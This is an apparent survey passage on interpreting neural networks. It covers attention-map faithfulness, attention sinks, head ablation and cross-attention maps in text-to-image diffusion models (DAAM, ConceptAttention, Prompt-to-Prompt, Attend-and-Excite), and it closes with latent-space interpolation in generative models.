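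Another test measures how much attention weights vary by chance, using eight networks that differ only in their random seed. The weights varied widely between seeds for patients without diabetes, which makes the extreme alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. They were surprisingly stable for short film-review sentences.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversarial network to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this requires one set of trained parameters that works for every text. The training succeeded, but the attention weights could not move as far from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions.

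One test of whether the weights carry usable information is to give them to a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, weights from the recurrent network | Simple, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
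| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, so they tend to mark informative words. On film reviews, the adversarial weights did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the alternative maps are worse than the original ones.

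The same result also supports Jain and Wallace to some extent. The adversarial network scored 0.905 on full reviews, as well as the original did, although its weights were a poor guide to which words were informative. A recurrent network can therefore classify accurately while its attention map highlights the wrong words. Ordinary training seems to produce better maps but doesn't guarantee them. Like ROAR, the test with the simple network measures information about the correct label, not what the original network used.

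Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for a prediction, so they count it against attention if a different attention map would have given the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this requirement for faithful explanations, but argue that a plausible explanation doesn't have to be the only one, and that judging plausibility requires asking people. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments. Their results therefore can't be assumed to hold for transformers, which have many layers and heads.

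### Attention sinks

Transformer language models often place a large share of their attention on an attention sink, a token that has little to do with the text. The sink is usually the first token in the sequence, often a marker that only signals the beginning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

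The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight near zero. This encourages attention sinks. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, it puts its weight on the first token. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

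Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require attention sinks. In his example, a network must output the average of the earlier tokens' vectors at a trigger token, and zero at all other positions. It can't solve the task by shrinking all the value vectors to zero, because it needs their content at the trigger. So in a one-layer network whose error is small enough, almost all the attention at every non-trigger position must go to the first token. In deeper networks, at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

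If ReLU replaces the softmax, all the attention weights can be zero at once, and the network can solve the task without a sink. Small trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. This shows that the softmax can make a sink necessary, though sinks in large models may also have other causes.

Sinks distort attention maps in two ways. If the first token has a weight of 0.83, the other words share 0.17 and all look faint. If the program leaves out the first token and rescales the rest, a word with a weight of 0.05 rises to 0.29 and looks important, although the head may have been nearly inactive. A map should therefore include the weight of any omitted token. Plotting the length of each weighted value vector instead of the attention weight also helps, because a sink with a short value vector almost disappears.

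A network can depend on a sink even if the sink's content doesn't matter. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an experiment in which removing the first few tokens from a model's memory made its output collapse. Without the sink, the softmax has to spread the sink's weight over other tokens, whose vectors are not close to zero. Someone reading the results of a deletion test could easily mistake this effect for evidence that the first token's meaning mattered.

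*BOS Summary* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that sinks are always empty. They argue that the sink stores information about the whole input and influences what the model writes. *BOS Summary* also describes sinks in models that accept images, where they form on patches that contain little information. A bright patch of plain wall in an attention map may therefore be a sink.

### Switching heads off

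An attention map can suggest what a head does, but testing the suggestion requires an intervention. The weights alone may reveal little. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases where a prompt tells a language model not to use a word that it would otherwise have been very likely to use. Averaged over all heads, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed, while "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The average map therefore doesn't indicate why the model failed, although it could hide a few heads that behave differently.

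*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch attention heads off. The simplest method sets a head's output to zero and measures how much worse the model performs. The head may never normally output zero, so later studies often substitute its average output over many texts. A third method trains an on-off switch for each head, with a penalty for leaving heads on. Researchers have also edited heads to change what a model writes, for example to suppress toxic text.

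A 2019 study tested BERT's 144 heads this way and found that most made little difference to performance. Those heads may still contribute, because another head may supply the same information, as with occlusion. Kadem and Zheng point out that later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing head. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant, unless the researcher has also removed heads in combination.

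Switching off a whole head tests everything the head does, whereas an attention map usually suggests a narrower claim, such as that the head links "her" to "lawyer". To test that claim, a researcher could set only that weight to zero and see whether the model becomes less likely to interpret "her" as the lawyer. Zeroing an equally large weight on another word would serve as a control. The result also depends on whether the program rescales the remaining weights. If it does, the other words gain influence, and if it doesn't, the head's output shrinks.

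Wei and colleagues tried a similar intervention to study chains of thought with less computation. They set the attention weights on a sentence to zero in a single layer, then passed the result through a short network to the output, instead of deleting the sentence and rerunning the whole model. This needs only one full run of the model, however many sentences they test. But the other layers have already mixed the sentence's content into later positions, so the result can differ from what would happen if the sentence were absent.

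### Comparisons with other attributions

*Saliency-R1* compares attention maps with other attributions on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its own method starts from the attention weights but includes the value vectors and their effect on the output. The contribution of an image patch to a generated word is

c = Σ α (f(x) · u)

summed over all layers and heads, where u holds the output weights for that word. The dot product takes account of direction as well as length, so a long vector that does nothing for the word gets no credit. The calculation needs no backward pass.

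The table shows results for 1,000 captioned photographs after removing or restoring the 30% of pixels that each method ranks highest. The scores measure how probable the model's original reply remains, on a scale where a blank image scores 0 and the full photograph scores 100.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 |
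| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP, relevance propagation for transformers | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| *Saliency-R1* | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Raw attention did badly on both tests, and the two methods that take more of the network's computation into account did best. Rollout did well here, but its advantage depends on how many pixels the test removes. When only the top 5% were removed, its deletion score was 84.8, slightly worse than the 84.4 for raw attention, while the *Saliency-R1* method scored 71.0. Rollout therefore seems better at finding the broad area that matters than at picking out the most important patches.

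The *Saliency-R1* method counts only direct contributions, so it misses information that reaches a word through earlier words in the reply. For models that reason before answering, it also multiplies the attention weights between the image and the reasoning by those between the reasoning and the answer. This multiplication relies on rollout's assumption that an attention weight is a share of the information passed on.

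## Attention maps linking prompt words to parts of a generated image

The prompt enters a text-to-image diffusion model through cross-attention, so researchers usually start with the cross-attention weights to find which part of an image a word influenced. These weights form a table with a row for each position in the unfinished image and a column for each token of the prompt, and each row sums to 1. The map for "hat" shows the "hat" column, which holds the weight each position gives to that word, whereas attention maps of texts usually show a single row.

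### How DAAM builds a map

The best-known method is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the unfinished image to progressively coarser grids and then enlarges it again. It has cross-attention layers at several of these sizes, from 64 by 64 positions down to 8 by 8. In a 512-by-512-pixel image, one position on the coarsest grid covers 64 by 64 pixels.

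DAAM makes the map for a word in four steps:

1. It saves the weights that the image positions give to the word, for every head, layer and denoising step.
2. It enlarges each of these small grids to the size of the picture, with smooth interpolation between the positions.
3. It adds up the enlarged grids to get a total D for each pixel.
4. If the user wants a region with a sharp border, it keeps the pixels where D ≥ τ · max(D), with τ between 0 and 1.

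The cut-off in the last step depends on the word's highest total. Suppose the highest total is 50 for "cat" and 2 for "frog". With τ = 0.4, a pixel needs a total of 20 to count as cat but only 0.8 to count as frog. The pixel with the highest total always passes, so every word gets a region, however little attention it received. Every word also gets a region in a coloured map if the program scales each word separately. Tang and colleagues scaled some of their maps this way, and they warn that the weights behind the map for a comma were weak.

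Enlarging the grids also assumes that each position mainly affects the matching square of the finished picture. Tang and colleagues justify this by the convolutional design of the U-Net and the decoder, in which each step combines neighbouring positions. But the U-Net also contains self-attention layers, which carry information between distant positions. A word attended to at one position can therefore affect the picture at another, and DAAM records only the first position.

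### Weights depend on the other words

The softmax makes each word's weight depend on the scores of the other words in the prompt. Suppose an image position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we delete the first word and leave the other two scores unchanged, the second word's weight rises to 0.73. Its map becomes three times as bright at this position, although the word matches the position no better than before.

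The same effect can distort a single map. Suppose "hat" has a score of 1 at two positions, while "monkey" has a score of 2 at the first and −1 at the second. If these are the only words, "hat" gets a weight of 0.27 at the first position and 0.88 at the second. The map for "hat" is brighter at the second position only because "monkey" has a lower score there.

The marker at the start of the prompt often gets more weight than any word. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) report in *Attend-and-Excite* that Stable Diffusion consistently gives this marker a high weight, making it an attention sink. They leave it out, apply a new softmax to the remaining tokens, and interpret each result as the probability that the word is present in that patch of the image. As in text models, leaving out the sink can make a word with a tiny weight look dominant, so the map should also show how much weight the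 marker had.

### How researchers tested DAAM

Tang and colleagues tested their maps for nouns against hand-drawn outlines. They generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2 from ordinary photo captions, and another 100 from captions with the nouns swapped at random to get unlikely scenes. The score was the mean intersection over union, which is the area the map and the outline share divided by the area they cover together, times 100.

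For 80 common object classes, DAAM scored between 57.9 and 64.8, depending on the cut-off and the set of pictures. Marking the whole picture as the object scored about 20. On the ordinary captions, a good unsupervised segmentation method scored 35.8, but unlike DAAM it had no access to the prompt. When the test included all countable nouns, DAAM scored between 52.5 and 60.7.

These are good scores for a method that wasn't trained to find objects, and they show that the weights for a noun tend to gather where the object ends up. But the scores measure only location. Mask2Former, a network trained to segment photographs, scored 84.0 on the ordinary captions using only the finished picture and no information about how Stable Diffusion made it. So a high score can't be evidence that a map shows what caused the object.

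The other test covered words with no clear outline in an image. In a picture of people running, for example, it is hard to say whether "running" includes the arms. Tang and colleagues showed people a picture, its prompt and the heat map for one word, and asked how well the highlighting reflected that word. They collected three ratings for each of 2,800 words on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged close to "good", while maps for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". These averages exclude every word that at least one rater considered too abstract.

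The raters knew what the word meant and could see the picture, but they knew nothing about the computation, so they could judge only whether the maps looked plausible. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this when describing the study's aim, but they conclude that the two tests "prove the correctness" of the method. Testing whether the word caused the highlighted pixels would require changing the word, or the weights given to it, and measuring the effect on those pixels.

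### Choosing the attention heads

DAAM treats all heads alike, which may hide differences between them. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored each head for its relevance to concepts such as animals. They measured how each head divided its attention among words for different concepts while the model generated random pictures. The concept with the highest average weight got a point, so a head that often favoured animal words got a high animal score. They checked the scores by weakening the heads in order of relevance.

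Much the same team used these scores to draw maps in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they averaged only the 30 with the highest animal scores. On 100 pictures of animals, the overlap with the animal's outline was 0.777 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.754 for DAAM. Another network drew the outlines, so the comparison also depends on that network's accuracy.

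This small advantage depends on the number of heads. At the same cut-off, the overlap was 0.700 with 20 heads and 0.741 with 40, both lower than DAAM's. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it did best on these 100 pictures, so the advantage might shrink on new ones. The evidence that heads differ is stronger, since the 30 heads with the lowest animal scores reached only 0.617.

Separating the attention heads may be more useful for learning how a model interpreted an ambiguous word. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The map from the animal heads covered only the animal, and the map from the 30 heads most relevant to electronics covered only the computer mouse. This suggests that different heads supplied the two meanings. Weakening the electronics heads and regenerating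 the image from the same noise would test this. If the explanation is right, the computer mouse should disappear and the animal should stay.

### ConceptAttention

Newer image generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. The prompt's tokens and the image patches form one sequence and attend to each other, so every layer updates the words as well as the picture. It is hard to draw a map for a word that isn't in the prompt, such as "sky", because adding it to the sequence would change the other tokens and therefore the picture.

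*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with tokens that take in information from the image without affecting it. The user lists concepts, such as "dragon", "rock" and "sky", and the program adds a token for each. At every layer, the concept tokens attend to the image patches and to each other, but the image patches and the prompt's words do not attend to them. The program updates the concept tokens with the same weights the network uses for the prompt, so no extra training is necessary.

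The map does not come from the attention weights themselves. It compares the output vectors of the attention operation, which are the weighted averages of the value vectors. If o_x is the output vector of an image patch and o_c that of a concept, the map is

softmax(o_x · o_c), taken over all the concepts

For example, if a patch has the output vector (2, 1), "cat" has (1, 0) and "sky" has (0, 1), the dot products are 2 and 1, so the patch counts as 0.73 cat and 0.27 sky. The program averages these values over several layers. The values are relative, like the weights in DAAM. For a patch of water, they still add up to 1 across the listed concepts, even if "water" isn't one of them.

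Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs. They gave the program the kind of object in each photograph and a fixed list of background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". The table gives the mean intersection over union.

| Method | Model | Photographs with one main object | Photographs with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
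| Raw cross-attention | Flux | 59.9 | 27.0 |

The comparison with DAAM involves a different model as well as a different method. The comparison with raw cross-attention is fairer because both methods use Flux. Two parts of the design contributed to the gain. The score on photographs with one main object fell from 71.0 to 62.0 when Helbling and colleagues stopped the concept tokens from attending to each other, and to 65.0 when they left out the softmax over the concepts.

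These results measure how well the maps locate objects in existing photographs. Helbling and colleagues added noise to each photograph, passed it through Flux and read off the map. Flux didn't generate the photographs, so the map can't show what produced the objects in them. The attention maps of DINO, a network that recognises patterns in photographs but doesn't generate images, scored 69.4 on the photographs with one main object.

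The same limit applies to pictures that Flux generates. The concept tokens can't affect the picture, so a researcher can map the sky without altering it. But this also means that a map for "sky" only shows where the network's vectors resemble those of "sky". The sky may be there because of the word "dragon", because of the random starting noise, or because most landscapes in the training data have one. To find out, a researcher would have to change the prompt or the noise and generate the picture again.

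### Replacing the maps

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, showed that cross-attention weights do affect the picture. They worked with Imagen, a diffusion model from Google. Their program generates two pictures from the same noise, one from the original prompt and one from an edited prompt. In the edited run, it replaces the attention weights with those from the original run but keeps the value vectors of the new words:

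output = M_original V_edited

Here M holds the attention weights and V the value vectors. Each position in the image therefore mixes the new words' value vectors in the old proportions.

When Hertz and colleagues changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" in a prompt, the composition changed completely, even with the same starting noise. When they reused the attention weights from the original image, the cake kept its shape and position, and the lemons in the background turned into pumpkins. They also kept only the weights for "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt. The butterfly stayed much the same while its surroundings changed. Multiplying the weights for "fluffy" by a constant made a ball more or less fluffy.

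Cross-attention weights can override a word in the prompt. When the new prompt asked for a car but the program used the weights from a picture of a bicycle at every denoising step, the model drew a bicycle. Using the old weights for only some of the steps let the model draw a car in the same scene. The weights therefore carry information about shape as well as position.

The evidence is mainly example pictures, with no count of how often the method works. Most of the edits replace the weights for many words and heads at once, so they show that the weights together help determine the layout, but not that a bright patch in one averaged map produced the pixels under it. The butterfly and fluffy ball examples come closer to testing a single word's map.

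Tang and colleagues used the same technique to study adjectives. In their prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread over much of the picture. They then kept the attention weights from this prompt and changed the adjective. With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it became wooden. This supports the broad map, because the adjective affected pixels far beyond the shovel. It also shows that identical weights can produce different pictures, since the content comes from the value vectors. They found the same spread with coloured cars, where "green" also tinted the street.

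### Changing the words

A more direct test of a word's map is to change the word and see whether the highlighted pixels change. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) swapped similar words in captions, such as "dog" and "cat" or "zebra" and "horse". It compared the changed pixels with two kinds of heat map, one from attention and one estimating how much information the word carries about each pixel. The changed pixels often matched both maps well.

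In some cases, though, one new word changed the whole picture. In one such case, the correlation between the map and the changes was 0.25 for the information estimate and −0.21 for attention. A map could still be right about where the word directly affected the image, because a small change in an early step can spread through later steps and change final pixels elsewhere.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) look for the effect inside the denoiser instead. They remove one word at a time from a Stable Diffusion prompt and keep the starting noise the same. For each attention head, they compute a spike score, which measures how much the tokens' contributions differ between the two runs. They report that some heads specialise and that words' contributions change over the denoising steps.

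A score like this needs a control for the softmax. In the earlier example, deleting the first of three words raised the weights of the other two from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27, although their scores before the softmax had not changed. A head that gave a word a lot of weight could therefore get a high spike score even if the word had no effect on the picture. One control is to restore that head's output to its value in the original run. If the head carried the word's effect, some of what the picture lost should return.

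### Objects that never appear

Image generators sometimes leave out part of the prompt. When prompted for a cat and a frog, Stable Diffusion generated only the cat. The attention map for "cat" highlighted the cat, but the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. Chefer and colleagues conclude that in such cases the maps are misleading and can't serve as explanations. The attention weights still record which positions in the image used the word "frog", but a position can use a word without showing the thing it names.

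Attend-and-Excite, the method that Chefer and colleagues propose, tries to bring back the missing object. For each object in the prompt, it finds the position with the highest attention weight. It then takes the word whose highest weight is lowest and computes

loss = 1 − (highest weight for that word)

The program changes the unfinished picture slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then continues denoising. It repeats this during the first 25 of 50 steps, because later steps no longer move the objects. It blurs the maps before computing the loss, so that a single bright patch is not enough to make the loss low. Without the blurring, the model may draw something that resembles only part of the animal.

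In a study with 65 people, participants chose the pictures from Attend-and-Excite in 91% of their answers for prompts with two animals, those from a rival method called StructureDiffusion in 7%, and those from ordinary Stable Diffusion in 2%. Raising a neglected word's attention is a good way to get the object drawn, but the experiment doesn't show that the attention weights themselves brought the frog back. The program raises attention by altering the unfinished picture, which changes everything the denoiser computes from then on, not just the weights. Multiplying the weights for "frog" directly, as Hertz and colleagues did for "fluffy", would be a cleaner test.

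Chefer and colleagues also say that the maps become faithful explanations once both animals are present. Their evidence is that the maps fall on the right animals, which is again a test of location.

Overlap between two words' attention maps is another sign that an object is missing from the picture. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures when the two were similar, and in 61% when they were not. The maps also overlapped more for similar objects, averaging 46.7 compared with 22.9 for dissimilar ones. Both objects appeared in at most 36% of pictures when the overlap was high, and in more than 70% when it was low.

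Tang and colleagues take the overlap between the two maps as a sign that the model entangles similar objects. The overlap may also result from the model's failure to draw both animals. If the picture contains only a giraffe, positions on the giraffe are probably the best match for "zebra" too, so both maps highlight the same animal. Forcing the maps apart early in generation and then counting the animals would help decide between these explanations.

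Drawing all the maps on one scale can make a neglected word easier to spot. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) adds a concept partway through denoising and checks whether it appears in the final picture. For Stable Diffusion XL, it averages the concept's map over all the steps and uses the same minimum and maximum for every insertion time. The maps tend to be strong and compact at insertion times that usually succeed, and faint or scattered at those that usually fail.

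### Hiding the most attended tokens

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee that a token is necessary for the picture. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 3. At each denoising step, they found the token that received the most attention in each head and subtracted 10,000 from its score before the softmax, which reduced its weight to practically zero. In the middle layer they studied most closely, this token had received 9.5% of the attention on average.

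They did this for 553 prompts and measured how well each picture still matched its prompt, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The average change was −0.0005, within the 0.002 they had set as negligible. Hiding the top token in three layers, or the top five tokens in one layer, also made no meaningful difference. CLIP is a coarse measure. Chefer and colleagues point out that a picture of a cat alone can score well for "a cat and a dog". But a test using a different network, which answers questions about pictures, also showed no loss attributable to the sinks.

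The pictures themselves did change in a separate test on 64 prompts, where Wu and Summa hid either the most attended token or a random one from all heads of the layer at once. They measured the difference from the original picture with LPIPS, a score that is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they look less alike. It averaged 0.347 for the most attended token and 0.053 for the random one. Hiding five tokens gave scores of 0.436 and 0.104.

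Some of this difference is expected. The sequence has more than 4,000 tokens, so a token receives less than 0.025% of the attention on average. If the random tokens came from the whole sequence, hiding one would usually remove almost nothing. A comparison with tokens that received nearly as much attention would better show whether the top token is special.

When the number of hidden tokens rose to 10 or 50, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer gave lower scores if the hidden tokens were the most attended ones than if they were random. The match with the prompt stayed the same. The most attended tokens therefore seem to affect how the picture looks more than what it contains.

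More than 99.9% of these tokens came from the text, partly because the picture has far more positions, which all add to the attention that text tokens receive. The experiment shows that a token can be among the brightest in an attention map and still be unnecessary for matching the prompt. This may not hold for words such as "dog", because Wu and Summa have not identified the tokens, which could be padding or markers.

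The result is also consistent with Ran-Milo's proof that some tasks require attention sinks, because image generation may not involve such a task, as Wu and Summa point out.

### What a word's vector contains

The label on an attention map can be misleading too. The text encoder, a language network, processes the whole prompt before cross-attention begins and can mix information from one word into the vector of another. If the vector for "cat" contains information from "blue", a bright patch in the map for "cat" may also show where the colour entered the image.

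In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested how often a word's vectors contain information from the rest of the prompt. They encoded the full prompt, kept the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced all the others with the vectors of padding tokens, and generated an image. They then compared it with an image generated from the same word or phrase encoded on its own. If something else from the prompt appeared only in the first image, that information must have been in the vectors they kept.

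Information passed from one word or phrase to the other in about 11% of 15,950 pairs, taken from 1,053 prompts. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" contained nothing visible about green, but in "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" alone produced a billiard table. The 11% figure is approximate because a vision-language model classified the pictures, and its labels matched people's in 81% of the cases that people checked.

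An attention map for "pool" would presumably cover the billiard table, correctly showing that those positions drew on the vector for "pool". But the map would not show that "table" had changed the meaning of that vector. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts with ambiguous words for which the model generated images with the wrong meaning. For "bats fly around a baseball stadium", for example, the model generated baseball bats. In 93% of these cases, the word's own vectors already produced the wrong meaning.

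Kaplan and colleagues then replaced these vectors with ones computed from only the word and its immediate modifiers. The share of misread prompts fell from 94% to 14% on one version of Flux and from 79% to 20% on another. This is strong evidence that the text encoder caused most of these errors. The researchers had selected the prompts because models misread them, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary prompts.

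A map can also show the wrong part of a word. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. In phrases and words of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the object on their own. Removing those tokens left nearly all the successful pictures intact and reduced failures from 16.5% to 13%. Anyone mapping a word with several tokens should therefore look at each token separately, or at least say how they combined the tokens.

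These results are mainly for Flux, whose text encoder lets every token draw on every other. Chefer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion with CLIP's text encoder. They say that in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" the vector for "cat" receives information from "blue", which would explain why bringing back a missing cat also tends to give it the right colour. CLIP's encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so "cat" can draw on "blue". This difference between the encoders may explain the apparent conflict with the green dog. According to Kaplan and colleagues, CLIP's encoder also puts most of the meaning into one special token and leaves little in the others. Maps for individual words may therefore miss much of what the prompt contributes with this encoder.

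### Details the prompt leaves open

Some features of a generated image don't correspond to any word in the prompt. For example, the prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't mention gender. An attention map for "person" will probably cover the whole figure whether the model draws a man or a woman, so it can't explain why the model drew one rather than the other.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that determine details the prompt leaves open, such as a person's gender. They generated many pictures from the same vague prompt, used a classifier to label each as showing a man or a woman, and trained probes to predict the label from the denoiser's internal activity. The probes were clearly more accurate when they used activity after self-attention layers, which pass information between image positions, than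 after cross-attention layers.

A probe shows only that the information is present, so Zaleska and colleagues also intervened. They took the direction in which activity for the two labels differed and pushed the activity along it, choosing at random between man and woman for each batch of pictures. They measured bias as the distance between the actual shares of men and women and an even split:

bias = √((share of men − 0.5)² + (share of women − 0.5)²)

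Without intervention, the gender bias was 0.564, or a split of about 90 to 10. Intervening after self-attention reduced it to 0.085, or about 56 to 44. Intervening after cross-attention in the same network blocks reduced it only to 0.365, or about 76 to 24. Intervening after self-attention also worked better for age and race, by a larger margin than for gender in the case of age and a smaller one in the case of race.

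Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention makes these choices by turning random cues in the starting noise into a consistent person. For example, a hint of lipstick in one place and a hairstyle in another may reinforce each other. The intervention supports a large role for self-attention, but when they retrained the layers instead of adjusting their activity, self-attention gave better results for gender and cross-attention gave better results for age and race.

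The approach also worked for choosing between particular people. Stable Diffusion XL usually answers "a photo of the USA president" with Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Pushing the 20 self-attention layers with the most accurate probes towards Obama succeeded in 83 of 100 pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Pushing all 70 layers succeeded in 91% but damaged the pictures. Every prompt contained the word "president", so its presence alone can't explain which president appeared.

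## How latent interpolations are drawn and how straight paths go wrong

To draw a latent interpolation, a researcher picks two latent vectors, chooses a path between them and decodes evenly spaced points along it. The simplest way to get the vectors is to sample them from the distribution used in training. To start from real photographs, the researcher must use an encoder or search for vectors that reproduce them. A printed row often shows only about ten images, so readers can miss a sudden change between two neighbours.

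Linear interpolation, as in the row of portraits, follows the straight line z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁. Spherical interpolation comes from a 1985 method for animating rotations. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the path is

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)·z₀ + sin(tθ)·z₁] / sin θ

When both vectors have the same length, every point on the spherical path between them has that length too. For example, the spherical midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1, while the linear midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71.

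### Why the midpoint is too short

Most generators train on vectors whose d entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The square of each entry averages 1, so the squared length of the vector is close to d and its length is close to √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.71 whatever the value of d, so when d is 512, nearly all the vectors have lengths between 20 and 25.

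Each entry of a linear midpoint is the average of two independent draws, which halves its variance. The midpoint's length is therefore about √(d/2).

| Dimensions | Typical length | Length of linear midpoint | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 9 |
| 16,384 | 128.0 | 90.5 | 53 |

A generator with 512 latent dimensions could train on billions of random vectors and never receive one of length 16 or less. Such short vectors are rare because a high-dimensional space has very little volume near its centre, even though the bell curve is highest there. Halving the radius of a ball in 512 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁵¹².

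In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) worked through the case of 100 dimensions and recommended spherical interpolation instead of straight paths. Two independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so their spherical midpoint is about 0.71(z₀ + z₁), which has a typical length for a latent vector. In White's examples from a generative adversarial network, the linear paths produced weak images near the middle and the spherical ones did not.

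Spherical paths, however, can stray from the images they are meant to connect. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann, 2017) compared spherical and straight paths on a generator of celebrity faces. On the spherical paths, the discriminator's score stayed level, but the faces in between often had little to do with the two at the ends. On the straight paths, the score dropped sharply around the midpoint and the images degraded badly. This was a harsh test of both methods because the two vectors lay on opposite sides of the origin, so the straight path passed close to it and the spherical path had to go halfway around the sphere.

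### Changing the distribution

Kilcher and colleagues prefer to keep straight lines and change the random vectors used in training. They draw a direction at random and draw the length separately, so that short vectors are common in any number of dimensions. In their examples, straight paths then gave smooth transitions. Faces midway along the paths tended to be ordinary and looking straight ahead, perhaps because all these paths pass near the same point.

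Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, wanted midpoints to have exactly the same distribution as the endpoints. They show that this is impossible for any distribution with a finite mean, unless it always produces the same vector. The Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean, does meet this requirement, because the average of two independent Cauchy numbers has the same distribution as each of them. But the Cauchy distribution occasionally produces enormous values, so a generator trained on it will always draw some failed images.

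Both of these remedies require training a new generator. Normalised interpolation works with an existing one:

z(t) = [(1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁] / √((1 − t)² + t²)

*Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework* (2021) notes that this path matches the bell-curve distribution exactly, while linear and spherical paths do not. But when the endpoints are close together, the path moves away from both before coming back. If they are the same vector, it reaches 1.41 times that vector's length at the midpoint. Spherical interpolation is therefore the safer choice for two similar photographs.

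Short vectors degrade images more in some generators than in others. Leśniak and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce the reported breakdown. Their network drew recognisable, though noisy, faces near the centre even with 200 dimensions. This ability appeared late in training, so they suspect some of the reported failures came from weak networks or stopping training too early. Vectors that were much too long did produce unrealistic images with heavily saturated colours. A researcher can check a particular generator by shrinking random vectors to the length of a linear midpoint and decoding them.

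### Equal latent steps and unequal image steps

A path of vectors with typical lengths can still produce images that change at an uneven rate. The Jacobian, J, describes how fast they change. It is a table of derivatives with a row for each pixel value and a column for each latent coordinate. A small latent step Δz changes the image by approximately JΔz, and the squared size of this change is

‖JΔz‖² = Δzᵀ(JᵀJ)Δz

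The matrix JᵀJ is called the metric. It converts a small step in latent space into a distance between images, and it usually differs from place to place. Adding up these distances gives the length of the decoded curve:

length = ∫₀¹ ‖J z′(t)‖ dt

where z′(t) is the rate at which the latent vector moves.

A simple example is a decoder with one latent coordinate, z, and one pixel. The pixel's brightness rises from 0 to 0.1 as z goes from 0 to 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.9 as z goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and from 0.9 to 1 as z goes from 0.6 to 1. J is the slope, which is 0.25 in the outer parts and 4 in the middle. If z moves from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the brightness changes by 0.025 in each of the eight outer steps and by 0.4 in each of the two middle ones. A viewer would see almost no change, then a sudden jump, then almost no change again.

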